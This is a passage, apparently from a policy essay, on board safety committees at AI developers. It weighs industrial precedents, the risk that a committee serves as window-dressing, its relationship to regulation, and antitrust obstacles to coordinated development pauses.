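Some critics think a committee mainly shields managers from criticism. Massey had one for almost two years before 29 miners died. Schuett acknowledged that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and cited an old concern that being seen to be audited may matter more to an organisation's reputation than what the auditors find. A weak committee can do harm if it makes regulators and employees less vigilant. A board should not present its committee to the public as a safeguard unless the committee has staff, access and the power to stop work.

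A board safety committee can complement regulation, which produced the quickest changes in the industrial cases and which Schuett thinks AI will eventually need. Regulators missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse and the trouble with part removals at Boeing, partly because they saw less than the companies did. A committee with its own staff can act before a regulator has opened a case. A law could also require the committee and protect its powers, which would make it harder for a chief executive to abolish.

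The hardest objection to a strong committee is that if it delays a careful developer's model, a less careful rival may take the lead. A six-week delay would take up more than a third of the usual 110 days between major releases. Rushing can also be expensive. Schuett noted that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes were an embarrassment, not a safety failure, and investors may not punish a hidden danger.

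Most of the choices above, such as reporting lines and access to records, would hardly slow a company down. Long pauses would, and a board can't solve that problem alone because rivals would have to pause too. Competition law may discourage companies from agreeing to pause together. Thomas suggested that Congress exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Until then, he argued, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would protect them from antitrust claims.
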